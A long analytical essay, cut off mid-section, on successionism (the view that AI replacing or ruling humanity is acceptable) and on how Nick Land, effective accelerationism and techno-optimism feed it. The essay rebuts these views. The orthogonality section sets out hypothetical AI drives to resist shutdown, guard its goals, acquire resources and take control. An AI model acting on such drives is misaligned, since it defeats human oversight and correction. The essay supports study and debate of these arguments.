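# Accelerationist and techno-optimist ideology as a source of successionist attitudes

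## What successionism is and which writings are said to feed it

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity is acceptable, desirable or required. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, brought together some of the people drawn to this view at the New York Academy of Sciences, for an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included staff of the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US government policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. In his own talk, which drew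 loud applause, Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether people should stand in the way if AI could carry it further.

Over drinks afterwards, the guests described different goals. Some were transhumanists, who hope to remake the human species with technology and keep some version of it going. Others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if nobody did, because AI systems have learned from human text and something of the human spirit would live on in them. Several guests did not call themselves "successionists".

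### Control and experience

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, coined the term "successionism." It covers two events, and a person can welcome one and dread the other. In control succession, AI systems rather than humans make the decisions that steer the future, though humans may still be alive and living comfortably. In experiential succession, humans are gone, and AI systems are the beings whose experiences give the world value.

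Control succession comes in degrees. At the mild end, which barely counts as succession, a government might give AI systems some of the work that bureaucracies do now, because software could be harder to bribe, while people still chose the government's purpose. At the far end is the belief that humans should not be the ones who judge and choose, whether about the world or about their own lives. Much of the argument in late 2026 was about positions between these two, under the label "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes handoverism as the idea that humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. Teslo's main example is the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the aims they wanted it to have.

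Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that people who favour some transfer of authority often point to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive less. By the same reasoning, once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person can, refusing to hand over control starts to look irrational, or even unethical. But a passenger in a self-driving car still picks the destination and can get out. The safety record only justifies delegating a task whose goal a person has set, while full control succession also gives up setting the goals.

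Experiential succession has fewer defenders. Teslo does not think the position is common, and considers "The Silicon Man", an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, the best account of the impulse. Davis calls humans an intermediary step and a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Support for handover may be much wider. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community favours it. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing, which is a reason for some caution about the estimate.

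The two kinds also rest on different premises. Experiential succession is worth wanting only if AI systems have experiences, because otherwise nothing could go well or badly for anyone in a world containing only AI. The case for control succession assumes that AI would make better decisions than people, which could be true even if AI had no experiences. Evidence about machine consciousness therefore matters much more for experiential succession than for control succession. Experiential succession would also end human control, since no humans would remain, but humans could lose control and survive. Mills reports Elon Musk predicting such an outcome, in which people live "like pet Labradors" under superintelligence.

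Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, objects that the term "successionism" hides a larger group. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want newly built AI systems to displace humans from people who want transformed humans, merged with machines or uploaded to computers, to take over from the biological species. Many in the second group reject AI successionism outright. Torres also distinguishes a "replacement view", on which the old species should go, from a "coexistence view", on which it may stay, and argues that coexistence would not last because posthumans would have no reason to keep useless humans around.

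Torres is right that these are different positions, which is a reason to define successionism narrowly. Someone who hopes to upload their own mind wants to continue in another form, which is different from wanting an AI to replace them. The claim that coexistence would collapse is a forecast about how posthumans would behave. It may be correct, but it does not show that people who favour coexistence want anyone replaced.

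### Inevitable, natural, good

Arguments for succession tend to shift between three claims. The first is that succession is inevitable. The second is that it is natural, in the sense that it continues the process that produced humans, usually said to be evolution. The third is that it is good, or at least no worse than the alternative.

Claims that something is inevitable, that it is natural and that it is good each need their own support, as floods show. Once a neglected dam has cracked through, the flooding of the town below is inevitable, but it is not natural, because people built the dam and let it decay. A spring flood in a valley with no dam is natural, but the people who live there don't conclude that it is good. It is also not inevitable if the town builds a levee in time.

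The shift from predicting that AI will succeed humanity to saying that it should is easy to miss. Vox's summary, in which successionists believe that AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution, combines a claim about what is good with a claim about what is natural. Mills reports a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity "will — and in many cases should" hand authority to superintelligent systems, which is both a forecast and a recommendation. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said society should never give up self-determination for efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Mills's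 report uncharitable and sees in it a line that often comes from OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, while Connor Williams does not believe Amodei's denial.

Other people in the industry think succession is inevitable without thinking it is good. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, lectured at Harvard in October 2026 on what he called a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share this view "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and not because they agree that it would be good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus, and later published the lecture as a personal essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). Teslo met the same attitude in someone who builds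 AI at a large laboratory. This person said of rule by a benevolent AI, "It's not my preferred outcome", but saw no other option for humanity after superintelligence and thought superintelligence could not be stopped.

That combines two forecasts, that superintelligence will be built and that handover will then follow, and they are not equally secure. Mowshowitz comes close to accepting the second, having seen no alternative plan that is less bad, but names one way out, which is not to build superintelligent AI. Handover is therefore "inevitable" only if someone builds superintelligence, which depends on what people decide. Even an unconditional forecast would settle little about whether handover is good, because an outcome that nobody can prevent, and that nobody is to blame for failing to prevent, may still be a catastrophe.

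### Three bodies of writing

According to Vox, effective accelerationism, an online pro-technology movement, has amplified the successionist vision. The movement is related to Nick Land's older philosophy and has a better-known ally in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Critics of successionism tend to have one or more of these three in mind.

Land, a British philosopher, taught at the University of Warwick, where he and fellow philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. His texts from the 1990s present capitalism as a process that will leave humans behind, and they had a small readership of students, theorists and artists. He resigned late in the decade, moved to Shanghai, and became a leading figure of the "neo-reactionary" right, which is hostile to democracy.

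Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 with posts by the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos" and "bayeslord", which gained a following among programmers, founders and investors. "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose company aims to build extremely efficient computers. Verdon draws on thermodynamics to argue that the universe tends towards more intelligence and that people should help it along. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", where "substrate" means the material a mind runs on.

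Andreessen, who co-created the first widely used web browser, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023 for the technology industry and a public that had grown suspicious of it. Techno-optimism is the view that technology is the main cause of human improvement and should advance with few restraints. The manifesto describes markets and technology as a single "techno-capital machine" and calls it perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". This appears to be the opposite of successionism, so the manifesto's inclusion among the writings said to feed successionism needs to be justified.

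### The several meanings of "accelerationism"

The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" in 2010 as a criticism of certain French thinkers of the 1970s, among them Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Noys read the French writers as answering that one should break through this barrier by making capitalism more extreme: "the worse the better". Alex Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, quotes that definition and names Land, who did not call his own philosophy accelerationism, as the person who pushed the strategy furthest. Vincent Lê's *The no-human future* (2026) points out that Noys's 2010 book does not mention Land by name. Noys made the link explicit only in a second book, in 2014.

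Since then the word has spread to people who otherwise have little in common. Williams and Nick Srnicek used it for a left-wing programme. They argue that capitalism now holds technology back and that the left should take over existing systems of finance, production and logistics and use them for collective ends. Williams says explicitly that political action, not technological change alone, must bring this about. The aim is for people to govern themselves more effectively, which is nearly the opposite of control succession.

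White supremacists use the same word for a strategy of terror. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to "accelerationism", by which he meant violence that destabilises society to hasten its collapse. In 2024 the head of Australia's security agency listed accelerationists among the country's terrorist threats, referring to neo-Nazis of this sort. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) compares them to the far-right bombers of 1970s Italy, who hoped that disorder would make people want authoritarian rule. Neither the left-wing programme nor the terrorist strategy proposes that AI should replace humanity, so neither belongs in an account of where successionist attitudes come from.

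Noys says e/acc borrows ideas from Land and from science fiction, and describes its aim as spreading human consciousness through the universe, "or whatever replaces that consciousness". Lê, who counts Andreessen among the people who have identified as effective accelerationists, thinks the movement misses Land's point when it promises humans a technological paradise.

Similarities among these texts do not show that the texts changed anyone's mind. A technologist who quotes Verdon may have got the idea of succession from him, or may have held it for years and found e/acc a convenient way to express it. Vox reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. That was seven years before e/acc existed, which is some reason for caution about treating e/acc as the source of the idea. It is an open question whether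 these writings produced the attitude, strengthened it or only provided a vocabulary for it.

Even if accelerationist or techno-optimist writing did feed successionism, that would not show successionism to be false. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why successionist ideas spread "irrespective of their truth value", and a good answer would not settle whether they are true. People can pick up true beliefs from poor sources, as when a child learns from a horoscope column that Jupiter is the largest planet. But someone who thinks succession is good only because a piece of writing made it sound like a law of physics does not yet have a reason to think so, if the writing would have been just as convincing had succession been terrible.

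## Nick Land: capitalism as an intelligence that leaves humans behind

Land was writing about machines replacing humans almost thirty years before e/acc existed. His texts are hard to summarise because many are half fiction. "Meltdown", which he first read aloud in 1994, mixes economic history with gunfights and designer drugs in a ruined Los Angeles. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, few people at the time understood what he was talking about. His later blog posts and magazine articles are plainer, and together with the 1990s texts they contain an argument that a reader can follow and test.

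Land argues that markets and machines drive each other's growth in a loop that behaves like an intelligence. Humans are material for this loop, which does not exist to serve them. In his view, all values come from selection, the process in which some things survive and multiply while others die out. The only real goals are therefore those that help an intelligence survive and grow, and an intelligence that improves itself for its own sake will beat one that keeps some other aim. If this is right, control succession is inevitable and objecting to it is sentimental.

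### A loop that feeds itself

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* begins with a distinction from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because the room is too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks modern capitalism is a positive feedback circuit, in which "commercialization and industrialization mutually excite each other in a runaway process". Trade rewards whoever produces more cheaply, so producers buy machines. The machines turn out more goods, which need larger markets, and the profits from those markets pay for better machines. Deleuze and Guattari called this kind of escape from fixed limits "deterritorialization", and Land writes that accelerationism has never really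 talked about anything else.

"Meltdown", as it appears in Land's collected writings, *Fanged Noumena*, opens with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity" while "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". (Andreessen later used the same compound in "techno-capital machine".) An earlier text, "Machinic Desire" (1993), presents the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, by The Dangerous Maybe, treats its title as Land's fundamental thesis and explains it as the claim that capitalism is the process by which artificial superintelligence becomes actual.

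Markets already do some of what minds do. Prices bring together information that no single person has, firms try different methods, bankruptcy removes many of the failures, and rivals copy what worked. In *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, Tyler describes Land's capitalism as a process that learns and mutates. On this view, competing companies make this process faster and more concentrated when they build AI. None of this requires capitalism to be conscious or to have a plan. Land calls it a "teleonomy", a term biologists use for something that looks purposeful although only a mechanism produced it, as a wing looks designed for flight.

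But runaway growth by itself is not intelligence. A forest fire spreads faster by drying out the wood ahead of it, without learning anything. Trial and error could make capitalism something like an intelligence, but so far that has mostly gone through people, who decide what to buy, what to fund and when to give up. An article in the art magazine Spike finds Land's vision in the current flow of money between AI companies and chip makers, and describes his prose as "less theory-fiction than an accurate description of the present". The same article describes the American economy as a house of cards that AI spending holds up. A speculative bubble is also a positive feedback loop, since rising prices attract buyers who push prices higher, and it ends when the buyers run out.

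"Meltdown" lists the dates at which history passes through "compression thresholds": 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one, so the series converges on 2012. The next line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The text is partly fiction, and a missed date does not refute the mechanism it describes. But Land seems to have picked the dates to fit the pattern, and any sense of inevitability a reader gets from the passage comes from the arithmetic.

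### Humans as material

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction*, Land writes of the capitalist process: "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." "Meltdown" is blunter: "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag." It also argues that competition gives firms a reason to replace workers with machines wherever the machines are cheaper. Land traces this replacement task by task, from pedals and levers through the production line to workplaces where machines register and direct a worker's smallest movements. Owners don't control the process either. They gain from it only as long as they put profit first, because an owner who puts something else first loses business to competitors who put profit first.

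The point about wages is ordinary economics. Calling humanity a temporary host is a much stronger claim, because people are customers, voters and holders of legal rights as well as workers, and Land needs all of these roles to disappear. Firms run by AI could conceivably sell chips and electricity to one another without any human customers. But this would require states to let software own property and to enforce its contracts, which they could refuse to do.

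Land thinks they cannot refuse for long. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* reports his view that capitalism has consumed every attempt to direct the process beyond capitalism, and classes that view as a form of historical determinism. Even if Land is right about those attempts, stopping succession would require an effective limit on one of capitalism's products, not an end to capitalism, and there are precedents for such limits. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut back chemicals that were profitable and used worldwide but were destroying the ozone layer, and production of the main ones has since almost ended. That was an easier case than AI, because substitutes existed and the chemicals gave no country power over its rivals.

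### Values as products of selection

In the blog post "Hell-Baked", Land accepts the label "Social Darwinist", by which he means that no part of a human being stands outside evolution and could judge it. He argues that eyes, intelligence and affection exist because an enormous number of less fit creatures died early, so everything of value came out of something like hell. He adds that wherever the killing lets up, what it produced begins to decay, which implies that sheltering humanity from competition would let it decay.

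Land is right about some of the biology. Selection did shape human capacities, and traits do decay when selection stops maintaining them, as when fish that live for many generations in dark caves lose their eyes. But he draws the wrong conclusion from this. Parental love spread because children whose parents neglected them were more likely to die. A parent who learns this does not conclude that some of their own children ought to die, or that the deaths of other people's children were a good thing. Selection explains why people love their children, but that is no reason for them to let it decide what they should want now.

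People can also correct mistakes before they kill anyone. A scientist can drop a bad hypothesis, and an engineer can redesign a bridge that collapses in a computer model. Land counts science as a kind of selection because experiments eliminate theories. If that kind of selection is enough to keep value from decaying, then humans can direct selection for as long as they exist, and nothing in "Hell-Baked" requires replacing them.

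### Orthogonality and the basic AI drives

Land's post "Against Orthogonality" attacks the orthogonality thesis, which many people who worry about AI accept. The thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form, that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist, from a strong form, that building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

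Arbital supports the thesis with a story about an alien who offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning, so a mind can pursue a pointless goal intelligently.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described "basic AI drives", aims that are useful for almost any final goal. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to keep the lamp in a lighthouse lit. It will try to stay in existence, because if someone switches it off, nobody may tend the lamp. It will try to get money, electricity and spare parts. It will also try to become more intelligent, so that it can predict storms and outwit anyone who might cut the power, and it will resist changes to its goal, because without that goal it would let the lamp go out. An AI whose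 only final goal is to keep the same lamp dark will try to survive, gain resources, become more intelligent and keep its goal for the same reasons. Someone who watched the two systems for years might not be able to tell them apart until one of them got control of the lamp.

Land accepts the Omohundro drives and uses them against the orthogonality thesis. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* reproduces the main passages. Land points out that even defenders of orthogonality admit that self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity are values that belong to advanced intelligence as such. He then claims that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes", because "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that everything valued for its own sake was first a means to something else and outgrew that role.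 The taste for sugar, for example, spread because sugar kept people's ancestors alive, and people now enjoy sweet things for their own sake. Land adds that anyone who looks outside nature for a higher purpose has no prospect of finding one.

### Why shared means do not make a shared end

The two lighthouse systems share every basic drive but have opposite goals. If something is useful for every goal, that gives every agent a reason to pursue it, but only as far as it serves the agent's own goal. Almost everybody needs money, whatever they want out of life, but it would be strange to conclude that money is the only thing anybody wants.

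Land's sentence about nature also undermines his argument. If overgrown means turn into terminal values, then terminal values exist, and judging by humans, there are many of them. People care about friendship and abstract mathematics long after these have stopped helping them survive, and couples who enjoy sex use contraception. Selection turned a few useful tendencies into a great variety of ends. Land's argument requires that these ends be nothing more than the original tendencies, but the history of how they arose does not show this.

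Pollack thinks the sentence about nature may well be true, but he objects to the conclusion Land draws from it. He argues that Land cannot know that a search for purposes beyond nature must fail. And if there are no such purposes, Pollack writes, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. This is hard for Land to answer, because if no purpose has authority over people, the growth of intelligence has none either.

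Land's best attempt at an answer is a post called "Will-to-Think", which reworks a familiar thought experiment. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want people to die, which is supposed to show why an intelligent agent protects its present values. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he cannot anticipate, because only someone who has taken it could think the changes through. To refuse, Gandhi has to trust his current values over the ability to think about them. Land considers that position self-defeating because defending it requires thinking.

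There is something to this. Most adults would not want to be stuck with the values they had at ten, and they regard at least some of the changes since then as things they learned. But Gandhi has more than two options. He could ask what is in the pill, or look for a slower way to become more intelligent that let him examine each change as it came. He would have good reason to, because a change in the brain can alter someone's values without giving them any insight, as some head injuries do. And even a person who trusts reflection completely does not thereby make intelligence their final goal. A judge wants better evidence in order to reach the right verdict, and would be failing at the job if they wanted evidence for its own sake and no longer cared about the verdict.

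### What competition would select

Land has another argument for the same conclusion, which does not depend on persuading any human or machine. Even if an AI can have any goal, perhaps only some goals last. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an online essay, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can keep the pencil up for a while, but a small disturbance will eventually knock it over, and it will not right itself. The fullest version of the argument is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), which draws openly on Land. It grants that an intelligent paperclip maker could exist and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake have a systematic advantage.

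A simple calculation shows how strong this could be. Suppose there is a third AI next to the lighthouse that wants only to become more capable, so it reinvests all its resources, and that reinvested resources double every year. The AI that wants the lamp lit spends a tenth of its resources on the lamp each year and reinvests the rest, so its resources grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, while its rival's grow by a factor of 2. If they start out equal, the AI that lights the lamp has about 12% of its rival's resources after twenty years and about 0.5% after fifty.

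That argument depends on the lamp's share staying at a tenth, though. Running one lamp costs about the same however rich its keeper becomes, so its share shrinks towards nothing. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could reinvest everything and start making them only once it had won. *No Strong Orthogonality* acknowledges that such a system might do science "for now" as a means to an end, but identifies other disadvantages that it cannot postpone. It has to keep the idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes. It also has to stay committed to its goal after working out that the goal was an accident of its training, and turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. These disadvantages may be real, but the essay does not estimate their size, and if they are small, a head start or a good ally could easily matter more.

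Falling behind is also different from dying out. In the example, the keeper of the lamp still gets 80% richer every year, and it disappears only if its rival can take what it has. One reader of *No Strong Orthogonality* objected that ants thrive with very little intelligence because they fit their surroundings. The reply was that ants are not competing with humans to rule the future, and that if they were, humans could change the environment faster than ants could adapt. That seems correct, but it narrows the claim to selection now favouring intelligence among the contenders for control. Plenty of other things may survive in places the winner does not bother to take.

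Even if the argument succeeds, and power ends up with systems whose only goal is to become more capable, their success would not show that the outcome is good. Smallpox spread successfully for centuries. Land answers this in "Meltdown" by arguing that judging an infection from the outside requires some insulation from it, which nobody has from capitalism. He concludes that "viral efficiency is the terminal criterion", meaning that the only test left is how well it spreads. But people can judge an infection while they have it. A doctor with influenza can diagnose it and think it a bad thing to have.

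*No Strong Orthogonality* is more careful here. It allows that a real superintelligence might be "dangerous, cold, and utterly indifferent to whether we survive", but argues that a universe without humans at its centre could still have value, because other minds might also produce understanding and beauty. That is possible, but it is a separate claim about what is worth having, and those minds' victory over everyone else would not support it.

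### Whether coordination could limit selection

Any of the trillions of cells in a human body could leave more descendants, for a time, by ignoring the limits on its growth. Some do, and the result is cancer. Yet bodies usually suppress this competition for decades by repairing damaged DNA and destroying cells that go wrong. Governments, or one dominant power, might similarly control AI by deciding which systems anyone may build and shutting down those that grow at everyone else's expense.

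A follower of Land would point out that bodies got these defences by competing with other bodies, and that suppressing competition at one level only moves it up to the next. A country that held back its AI systems would still face countries that did not. This is a good objection to restraint by a single country, but it has much less force against a worldwide arrangement, which would have no outside rivals.

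Land's own objection is that there is no time. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction* describes "an implosion of social decision-making capability", in which faster events leave people less time to decide about them, until "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." Legislatures face this problem when they try to regulate software. But the time available depends on how fast the technology moves, and people might decide to change that speed. Land's conclusion follows only if it is already impossible to slow the process down, which is what he was supposed to be showing.

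*No Strong Orthogonality* admits that lock-in is a strong objection to its case. A system with a foolish goal might need to win only once, because it could then prevent any further competition. The essay replies that the system would always need a great deal of intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. That is probably true, but the system could stay intelligent and still keep its foolish goal. The AI that wanted the lamp lit could rule the solar system and think extremely hard about every threat to its rule, all in order to keep the lamp lit.

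### Between Land and his opponents

Jessica Taylor, who writes online as jessicata, rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and Land's alternative. Land described a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals but never defined it exactly, so Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* defines it as the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor doubts that many readers will accept this claim and addresses it only briefly. Standard models of an ideally rational agent leave open what the agent values and what it believes about questions that no evidence could settle. Taylor's own thesis, which lies between orthogonality and Land's view, is that as agents become more intelligent, their values tend to change but do not all converge.

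One of Taylor's arguments concerns an agent's ontology, its picture of what kinds of things exist. An agent's goals refer to things in that picture, which it revises as it becomes more intelligent. The AI that keeps the lamp lit began with a simple notion of a lamp that shines. Once it has learned physics, it has to decide whether an infrared beacon counts, and whether a perfect simulation of the lighthouse would do. The original goal doesn't settle these questions, so however the AI answers them, greater intelligence has changed what it is trying to do. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying an old goal over into a new ontology, and would give up this argument if someone found one.

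Another argument is mathematical. In the standard model, an agent picks the action with the highest expected value, which it calculates by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the world by the value of the action's outcome in that state, then adding up the results. Suppose the keeper of the lamp has to choose between equipment for storms and equipment for fog. One system thinks storms are four times as likely as fog and cares equally about having light in either. Another thinks storms and fog are equally likely but cares four times as much about having light in a storm. Both give storms four times the weight of fog, so they always make the same choice, and nobody could tell from the choices alone whether the systems differ in their beliefs or in their values. Beliefs plainly change as an agent gets more intelligent, and Taylor infers that values are unlikely to stay the same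 if the two are this hard to distinguish. Taylor ranks this argument below some of the others, which is reasonable because a system could still keep its beliefs and values separate internally even if an observer can't tell them apart.

Taylor also appeals to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not been proved or disproved. It works like a betting market among a growing number of computer programs. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, its probability can settle at different values depending on how the market started, even though it keeps shifting along the way to fit better with everything else. Taylor thinks the values of real agents may behave in a similar way, with some changing after further thought but not all agents converging on the same ones.

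Taylor's rough guess is that values lie only three degrees off the diagonal, which would make Land nearly right, but Taylor adds that it is unclear what question the guess answers. The reply that matters for successionism came in a comment from Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates. Dai argued that which values superintelligences get is as important as ever, as long as they can end up with different values and only some of those are values that humans hold or ought to hold. Taylor does not advise giving up either, and compares the situation to steering a boat in a current, where getting to the destination requires both accounting for the current and keeping hold of the tiller.

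Land's objection does apply to some arguments about AI risk. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people who worry about AI sometimes start with the modest claim that a clever machine could have terrible goals, then slide into the much bolder claim that intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other. The bolder claim makes hostile AI seem more likely than the argument for the modest claim justifies. But rejecting the bolder claim only implies that intelligence has some effect on goals, which is much weaker than Land's view that it replaces them all with itself.

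### Hyperstition

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit also developed the idea of hyperstition, a fiction that helps to make itself true. The simplest example is a bank run, in which a false rumour that a bank is about to fail makes depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Novels can work this way too. "Meltdown" takes its "Turing cops" and much of its other vocabulary from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), which made the word "cyberspace" famous before most people had used a computer network. Some of the people who later built the networks had read Gibson and used the word for what they were building.

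Land writes about hyperstition as if the future were reaching back to influence its own past. Martel, in a University of Chicago dissertation, finds the theory underdeveloped and calls hyperstition itself superstition that knows it is not, strictly speaking, true. The idea doesn't have to be taken literally, since people's picture of the future affects what they do now. This everyday version is sound, but it applies only where an outcome depends on what people expect. Expectations can make a bank fail or a currency rise, but they can't keep a bridge standing. Similarly, confident predictions of superintelligence can attract the money to attempt it, but they have no direct effect on whether the attempt works.

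Hyperstition fits badly with Land's claim that the outcome is inevitable. If machines replace humanity partly because people believe they will, then enough disbelief could have prevented it. Land could reply that capitalism will spread the belief whether people like it or not, because the story attracts investment. But he would then be predicting how people will respond to a story, which is harder than predicting how a mechanical process will run.

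### What Land recommends

Land's texts give mixed impressions of what readers should do. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction* declares that the point of analysing capitalism "is to do more of it", which sounds like advice. In the *Editors' Introduction* to *Fanged Noumena*, Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier describe Land as wanting capitalism to disintegrate society faster, whereas other theorists wanted to criticise this disintegration. But *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction* also says that nobody controls the process, and it ends with accelerationism's "colder variants" laughing at people who have just noticed the problem and want to act. If no one can stop the process, there is little point in urging people to resist it or to help it.

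In *The no-human future*, Lê reads all of Land's changes of position as driven by one motive, which is to attack the human habit of treating ourselves as the centre of reality. Around 1988 Land expected a revolt against capitalism to undermine this habit. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism's own technology would undermine it more effectively, because the prospect of a superintelligence would expose human intelligence as limited and accidental. Lê calls the result an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". Land does not promise that anyone will benefit. His claim that attachment to humanity is mere vanity is a debunking argument, and even if it is correct, it does not by itself give anyone a reason to build a superintelligence.

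McKenzie Wark, another theorist, would be wary of such a neat story. In Verso's *On Nick Land*, Wark prefers to think of writers as wandering through a garden of forking paths, and doesn't treat their later positions as if they had been there from the start. This caution is fair, because even on Lê's account Land reversed his view of what capitalism was good for, and a motive as broad as hostility to human self-importance could have led him in several other directions.

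Other readers find a programme in Land, or at least some practical guidance. In the discussion below *No Strong Orthogonality*, a reply apparently from the same writer ranks a pause in AI development first among the dangers ahead, followed by current attempts at alignment, which could lead to disaster or, "worse still, boring futures". That ranking implies a position on AI policy. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) draws nearly the opposite lesson. It describes Land as the sharpest thinker of accelerationism, and for that reason proposes working through his arguments to a new moral outlook that "doesn't abandon our own agency".

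Land's argument is also hard to use as a case that succession would be good. He calls the process "inherently nihilistic" because it has no purpose beyond itself. His argument is about what will take control. He does not claim that the machines deserve to inherit the universe, and his argument does not depend on whether they would have experiences, let alone good ones. It therefore bears on control succession and gives almost no support to experiential succession.

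The philosopher Reza Negarestani thinks the problem lies deeper, in the way Land argues. *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), which Negarestani wrote as a talk and describes as intentionally polemical, responds to Land and his followers and criticizes a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". Land's position could do this in two ways. "Meltdown" calls the institutions that defend human control the "Human Security System", so a follower can dismiss any objection as that system protecting itself. A follower can also count a successful forecast as confirmation of the theory and excuse a failed one as fiction. Negarestani, like Land, expects the human to change, but the two disagree about whether argument has any part in it. His earlier essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" argues that people can revise what it means to be human, perhaps beyond recognition, and that they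 do so by giving one another reasons and asking for them.

The complaint is fair against Land's writing of the 1990s. And if the only test of an idea is how well it spreads, then the success of "Meltdown" in finding readers is no reason to believe it. The complaint is weaker against *No Strong Orthogonality*, which lists the findings that would count against it. These include AI models that keep the exact goals of their training while their understanding of the world changes, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents devoted to intelligence. A defender who accepts such tests has to wait for the results and can no longer dismiss an objection as human self-defence.

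## The physics effective accelerationism appeals to

While Land argues from competition, Verdon and the other founders of effective accelerationism argue from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Their "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" describe a "thermodynamic bias" towards futures with greater and smarter civilisations, and cite a paper by the physicist Jeremy England and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England's work is serious physics, but it supports a much narrower claim than the one in the "Notes".

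Physicists have long known that when matter has settled at a fixed temperature, arrangements of its particles with lower energy are more likely. This rule fails for anything that keeps taking in energy and giving off heat, including every living cell, and nobody has found an equally general replacement. England proposed dissipative adaptation, the hypothesis that matter driven by an outside energy source tends, under some conditions, towards structures with a history of absorbing and dissipating more work. Work here means energy that arrives in an orderly form, such as a push or a beam of light. Matter dissipates it by turning it into heat that escapes into the surroundings.

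### Heat and the direction of time

England starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a billiard table. Without friction, a film of the rolling balls would look just as plausible backwards. With friction, the balls slow down and stop, and the cloth warms slightly. For this to happen in reverse, the atoms of the cloth would have to return the heat as a series of well-aimed kicks that set the balls moving again. The laws of mechanics allow it, but it is fantastically unlikely, and the Crooks relation gives the exact odds:

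P(path) / P(reverse path) = e^(Q/kT)

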